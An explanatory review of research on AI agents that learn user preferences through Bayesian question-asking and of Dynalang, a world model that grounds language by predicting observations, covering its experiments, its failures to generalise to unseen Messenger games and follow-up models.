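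Lin and colleagues suggest using the posterior to learn when to ask questions. A standard way to choose a question is to calculate its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. In the earlier worked example, one request for JetBlue left a 65% chance that the traveller likes JetBlue, 30% that they like expensive flights and 5% that they like cheap ones. If the assistant offered an expensive JetBlue flight or a cheap Delta one, it would already be 95% sure that they would choose JetBlue, so the expected gain would be only 0.29 bits. If it offered a cheap JetBlue flight or an expensive Delta one instead, the chance that they would choose JetBlue would be 70%, and the expected gain would be 0.88 bits.

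Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that picks questions this way. Their main text cites Qiu and colleagues but not the 2022 flight paper, so they developed the idea in parallel and did not directly follow up on that paper. One of their three tasks is very similar to FlightPref but uses films instead of flights. A simulated user has hidden weights for eight film attributes. The model asks ten questions about which of two films the user prefers, then recommends one of 40 others.

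On a scale where 100 means always recommending the user's favourite, the model's score rose from 50 to 90, close to the Bayesian program's 93. It picked the best film 35% of the time, up from 3%. This required training it to write out its estimate of the user's weights and a score for each film. A version trained without this step found the best film only 8.5% of the time. Giving this weaker version the Bayesian program's questions hardly helped, but an exact calculation based on its own questions recovered much of the lost accuracy. Like Gemma with the flights, the weaker version had trouble turning information about the user into a choice.

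The skill was also narrow, as a model trained on two of the researchers' tasks did no better than the original model on the third. Qiu and colleagues may have seen more transfer because hotels have more in common with flights than the other two tasks, working out hidden logic circuits and guessing words, have with films.

The film experiment leaves two parts of Lin and colleagues' suggestion for a flight assistant untested. The simulated users answer only yes, no or no preference, so the model never has to interpret a reply like "the cheap JetBlue one". It also always asks ten questions, so it doesn't have to decide whether another answer would be useful enough to justify asking.

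## How Dynalang learns what language means by predicting what comes next

Dynalang treats a sentence as evidence about what will happen next, whereas the flight model treats a request as evidence about what a traveller likes. In their conference talk on Dynalang, Lin and colleagues imagine someone telling a household robot, "We're out of milk." No particular action follows from this, so the robot might offer to buy some, choose a recipe without milk or carry on vacuuming. But it now has good reason to expect that it won't find milk if it opens the fridge.

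Dynalang is based on the hypothesis that much everyday language helps an agent predict observations, events and rewards, even though it may be only weakly tied to the best action. "The refrigerator is behind you" helps the agent predict what it will see if it turns around. "If you press the black button, the microwave will open" helps it predict the effect of an action, and "Microwave the bread" helps it predict which outcome will earn a reward. A single training objective, prediction, can therefore cover all three kinds of sentence, and the agent can learn from it at every step.

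### One time step

At each time step, Dynalang receives one video frame and one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The token is blank when nobody is speaking. A seven-word sentence therefore takes at least seven steps, and the agent can keep moving as it arrives. The words don't have to match what is on screen at that moment, because the model only has to retain the information for later steps.

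The rest follows the DreamerV3 cycle, with the token added. The encoder compresses the frame, the token and the running memory into a code, z, from which the decoder reconstructs both the frame and the token. After the policy chooses an action, the sequence model predicts the next code, ẑ.

When the next frame and token arrive, the encoder produces the actual code, and training compares it with the prediction:

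prediction loss = 0.5 × max(1, KL[z ‖ ẑ])

Both z and ẑ are probability distributions over possible codes. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the prediction was from the code that the encoder then produced. This loss changes only the prediction and treats the encoder's code as a fixed target. A second loss, with a weight of 0.1, keeps the prediction fixed and trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The other losses penalise mistakes in rebuilding the frame and the token, and in predicting the reward and the end of the episode. Rebuilding the token keeps the encoder from discarding the words.

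A sentence can lower the prediction loss by narrowing down what the model expects to see. Suppose a bottle is in one of six spots, two in each of three rooms, and the next frame will reveal which. If the model considers all six equally likely, the gap will be ln 6, or 1.79 nats, wherever the bottle is. If the memory contains "the bottle is in the living room", only two spots remain and the gap falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours a network that remembers the sentence and uses it. Since 0.69 is below the threshold of 1, this loss doesn't reward a more precise prediction.

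### From the sentence to the bottle

Lin and colleagues show this in HomeGrid, a simulated home they built for the project. The agent received "the bottle is in the living room" one token at a time while it kept exploring. At step 60, the researchers let the world model run ahead without new observations and decoded its predictions into pictures. In the pictures for steps 61 to 65, the bottle appeared in the last corner of the living room.

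During training, the agent had received sentences like the one about the bottle and later come across the objects they mentioned, but nobody had labelled the sentence with a picture of a bottle. In HomeGrid, the model trains on stretches of 256 steps, longer than a 100-step episode, so a sentence and the sight of the object can fall in the same stretch. The prediction error when the agent sees the object can then change how the network stores the earlier words, even if the agent gets no reward for finding it.

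The model also uses what the agent has seen to predict words. After the agent had seen plates on the kitchen counter and received the words "the plates are in the", the model's most likely next word was "kitchen". In another example, the agent had information that the papers and the bottle were both in the living room. The model predicted one future with the papers on the table and a reward for picking them up, and another with the bottle there and no reward. Both futures fit that information, so the predictions left the exact locations uncertain. Lin and colleagues offer these examples as qualitative evidence and don't measure how often such predictions are correct.

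### Learning to act, and where the reward comes from

As in DreamerV3, the policy learns from short imagined sequences. It has no separate language input. If the memory records that the bottle is in the living room and the task is to fetch it, imagined walks to the living room tend to end in a predicted reward, and the policy learns to go there.

Dynalang's agent receives its rewards from the environment. HomeGrid's program gives the agent 1 point for each completed task, and the instruction "get the bottle" helps the agent predict which action will earn that point. The agent learns this only by receiving rewards after such instructions. It doesn't infer why somebody wants the bottle or whether they would prefer something else. If Dynalang booked flights, a programmer would have to score every booking, whereas the 2022 model tries to infer those scores.

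### Testing where to put the language

The first experiment compares Dynalang with six other ways of adding language to DreamerV3. It uses Messenger, a game that Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) introduced in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid, collects a message from one character and delivers it to another while avoiding enemies. Each game comes with a short manual that describes the characters' roles. Crowdworkers paraphrased the manual's sentences, so "plane" may appear as "jet" or "flying machine". The grid shows only symbols, and the agent has to work out from rewards which symbol is the plane. In stage 1, the easiest, three characters stand still two steps away and the agent has to reach the right one.

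One of the six alternatives used a world model for images but gave language only to the policy. Another gave the world model a whole sentence at a time. The other four used T5, a pretrained language model, to combine words with images in different ways. Dynalang learned faster and scored higher than all six, although it learned its word representations from scratch.

The version that gave language only to the policy is the most direct test of the hypothesis, because it shares Dynalang's base algorithm. Dynalang outperformed it, which supports putting language into the world model. But nothing moves in stage 1, so the manual mostly helps to predict the reward and does little to help predict what the agent will see. The harder tests compare Dynalang with R2D2 and IMPALA, two model-free algorithms that differ from it in many other ways.

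### Hints in HomeGrid

HomeGrid has three rooms, two bins and an agent that sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. There are 38 tasks, such as finding the bottle or putting the papers in the recycling bin, and the agent has 100 steps to complete as many as it can. Each bin opens with one of three actions, and the correct action changes from game to game. A wrong action breaks the bin temporarily or permanently. Objects move at random.

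Lin and colleagues trained agents with task instructions alone and then with one kind of hint added. Some hints described where things were or would be. Others explained how to open a bin, or corrected the agent with "no, turn around" when it moved away from its goal. The agent could have learned all of this by exploring.

Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with instructions alone. R2D2 learned to use instructions and corrections, which are closely tied to reward, but its performance fell as the language became more diverse. IMPALA struggled to learn the tasks at all. These results match the hypothesis, since a sentence like "the plates are in the kitchen" is useful for prediction in any task but calls for action only in some.

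Each HomeGrid result comes from only two training runs with different random seeds, too few to show how much the scores vary by chance. A script generates the hints from fixed templates and the true state of the house, so the agent never has to deal with a vague or mistaken person. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) makes the language more varied. It keeps HomeGrid's hints, adds comments on what the agent has already done, and uses a GPT model to expand each template to 70 sentences. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reuses only HomeGrid's task instructions, on a smaller map because training on the original would take too long.

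The agents also differ in size. Dynalang has 281 million parameters in HomeGrid, compared with 27 million for R2D2 and 10 million for IMPALA. In Messenger, it has 148 million and the baselines have 9 to 10 million. Lin and colleagues found that enlarging the baselines didn't improve them. That is useful evidence, but the largest versions they tried had 37 million and 34 million parameters, at most a quarter of Dynalang's size. The size gap could easily explain why Dynalang scores higher overall. It explains less well why useful hints would make R2D2 worse, although a small network may have trouble ignoring words it can't use.

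Another possible explanation is that Dynalang simply gets more feedback because it has to rebuild every frame and word. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained R2D2 to rebuild its current observations too, but its performance hardly changed. This makes the explanation less likely, although R2D2 still didn't have to predict the future.

### Manuals, homes and answers

In the later stages of Messenger, the characters move, and stage 3 has five of them, including enemies that look identical to the message carrier and the goal. The manual might say that the fleeing wizard is the goal and the approaching one is an enemy, so the agent has to match words to patterns of movement. Lin and colleagues compared Dynalang with R2D2, IMPALA and EMMA, a model Hanjie and colleagues designed for the game. Dynalang learned faster and scored higher than all three, and only Dynalang made real progress on stage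 3. These results also come from two seeds.

The navigation test uses photorealistic scans of real homes. The agent receives an instruction such as "Exit the bedroom, go straight down the hallway", moves 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time, and has to stop in the right place. The training set has 10,819 instructions across 61 scenes. Dynalang succeeded far more often than R2D2, but not as often as the best specialised methods, many of which learn from expert demonstrations. The test shows that an agent can learn to follow instructions in a visually complex setting by predicting rewards. The reward was unusually informative, though, since the agent received a score at every step for getting closer to the goal.

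LangRoom tests whether the agent can speak, using a room with an object in each corner. The objects change colour after every question. When asked "what color is the ball?", the agent has to walk over, look, and say the right colour at the right moment. Dynalang learned to do this with a vocabulary of 15 tokens. With 10,000 tokens it failed until the researchers biased its speech towards the words its world model predicted would come next. It then did as well as it had with 15. The extra tokens were dummies and the answers were still just colours, so this tests whether the agent can search a large vocabulary.

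Because prediction is separate from action, the world model can also learn from text alone. Lin and colleagues blanked out the images and actions and trained it on TinyStories, a set of 2 million short stories (about 500 million tokens) written by GPT-4. When they then trained the agent on stage 2 of Messenger, it finished with a higher score than a version that used ready-made word representations from T5. Pretraining on a small number of Messenger manuals also closed much of the gap between T5 and learning from scratch. The team suggests that the stories helped because the model learned how text unfolds before it started to play, but the comparison doesn't separate this from the benefit of better word representations.

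### What happens in unseen games

Lin and colleagues report Messenger scores on the games the agent trained on. Hanjie and colleagues had also set aside 32 test games, in which every message carrier and goal plays a role it never had in training. If the dog is the goal in a test game, it was never the goal in the 44 training games. An agent can therefore do well in training by learning that dogs are never the goal, but it will then fail the test.

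This had already happened to an earlier model, txt2π. It won 98% of stage 1 training games but only 2.5% of test games. An agent moving at random won about 8% of training games. Txt2π did worse than chance because it had learned associations that were wrong in the test.

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang from its published code and tested it on the unseen games. Its win rate was near zero in all three stages, across five seeds. The original scores still imply that Dynalang used the manual in training, because two games can look identical and differ only in their roles. But it may have used the manual to recognise which of the 44 games it was playing, without learning to combine "dog" and "goal" in a new way.

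Nguyen and Lee suspect that Dynalang fails because it has no explicit mechanism for connecting each sentence to an object. Their own model, LED-WM, adds one to DreamerV3. For each character on the grid, it computes a number from the character's movement:

direction score = (unit vector from agent to character) · (unit vector of the character's movement)

The score is 1 if the character is moving directly away from the agent and −1 if it is moving directly toward the agent. The network combines the history of these scores with the character's symbol and compares the result with every sentence in the manual. It then places information from the best-matching sentences on the grid at the character's position. The network can thus link "the fleeing wizard is the goal" to a wizard that keeps running away before the world model makes any predictions.

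| Win rate on unseen Messenger games | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang, retrained | near zero | near zero | near zero |
| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |

The EMMA figures are the test results that Hanjie and colleagues reported. Nguyen and Lee list higher figures for the version that learned the stages in order (88%, 95% and 22%), but those are its win rates on training games. CRL is a model-free method designed to stop the agent from relying on accidental links between characters and roles.

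LED-WM is weakest in stage 2, where every training game has one character that chases, one that flees and one that stands still, while the test games mix these movements freely. When Nguyen and Lee tested new roles but kept the familiar mix of movements, LED-WM won 97% of games. So it can handle a dog in a new role, but has more trouble when all three characters chase it.

EMMA and CRL map language to actions without a world model, yet do far better than Dynalang on unseen games. This is a problem for a strong version of the Dynalang hypothesis. EMMA matches sentences to characters much as LED-WM does, so in this game, how a model connects words to objects seems to matter more for generalisation than whether it predicts the future.

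Nguyen and Lee's explanation is still a hypothesis, because LED-WM differs from Dynalang in other ways that could account for part of the improvement. It has no decoder, because they found that rebuilding the observations made the policy generalise worse. It also predicts rewards several steps ahead and gives more weight to rare outcomes in training. The retraining also didn't start each stage with the agent from the stage before, as Lin and colleagues had done. That could have hurt Dynalang in stages 2 and 3, but not in stage 1, where it also failed. A cleaner test would add only the sentence matching to Dynalang.

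The matching also limits LED-WM, because it requires each character's location. This is easy to get from a grid of symbols, but a household robot would first have to find the bowls in a camera image. Dynalang doesn't need these locations, which is why the same design could run on Messenger, HomeGrid and scanned homes.

### Dynalang in later research

In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) credit Dynalang with the "foundational insight" that understanding language and predicting the future can share one objective. They group it with LED-WM and with LUMOS, which learned skills inside a world model and transferred them to physical robots. Other researchers now start from large pretrained models. Some use a language model to predict the results of actions in text, and others generate video from a written description. Semantic World Models, also covered in the survey,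 answers questions about what an action would lead to instead of generating images. Using it to improve actions raised the success rate on one benchmark from 14% to 82%.

Researchers now also use prediction to train general-purpose agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that learns to simulate seven kinds of environment, which improves its later performance as an agent. Such models start with far more knowledge of language than Dynalang, which had to learn what a bottle was by encountering one.

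Generalisation is still the weak point. Zidan and colleagues write that researchers often claim their models can handle new combinations of familiar concepts, but rarely demonstrate it rigorously. *Tiresias* (2026), a November paper on a world model that also evaluates plans, states more broadly that no one has tested whether a world model can turn free-form instructions into reliable simulations and workable plans across domains.
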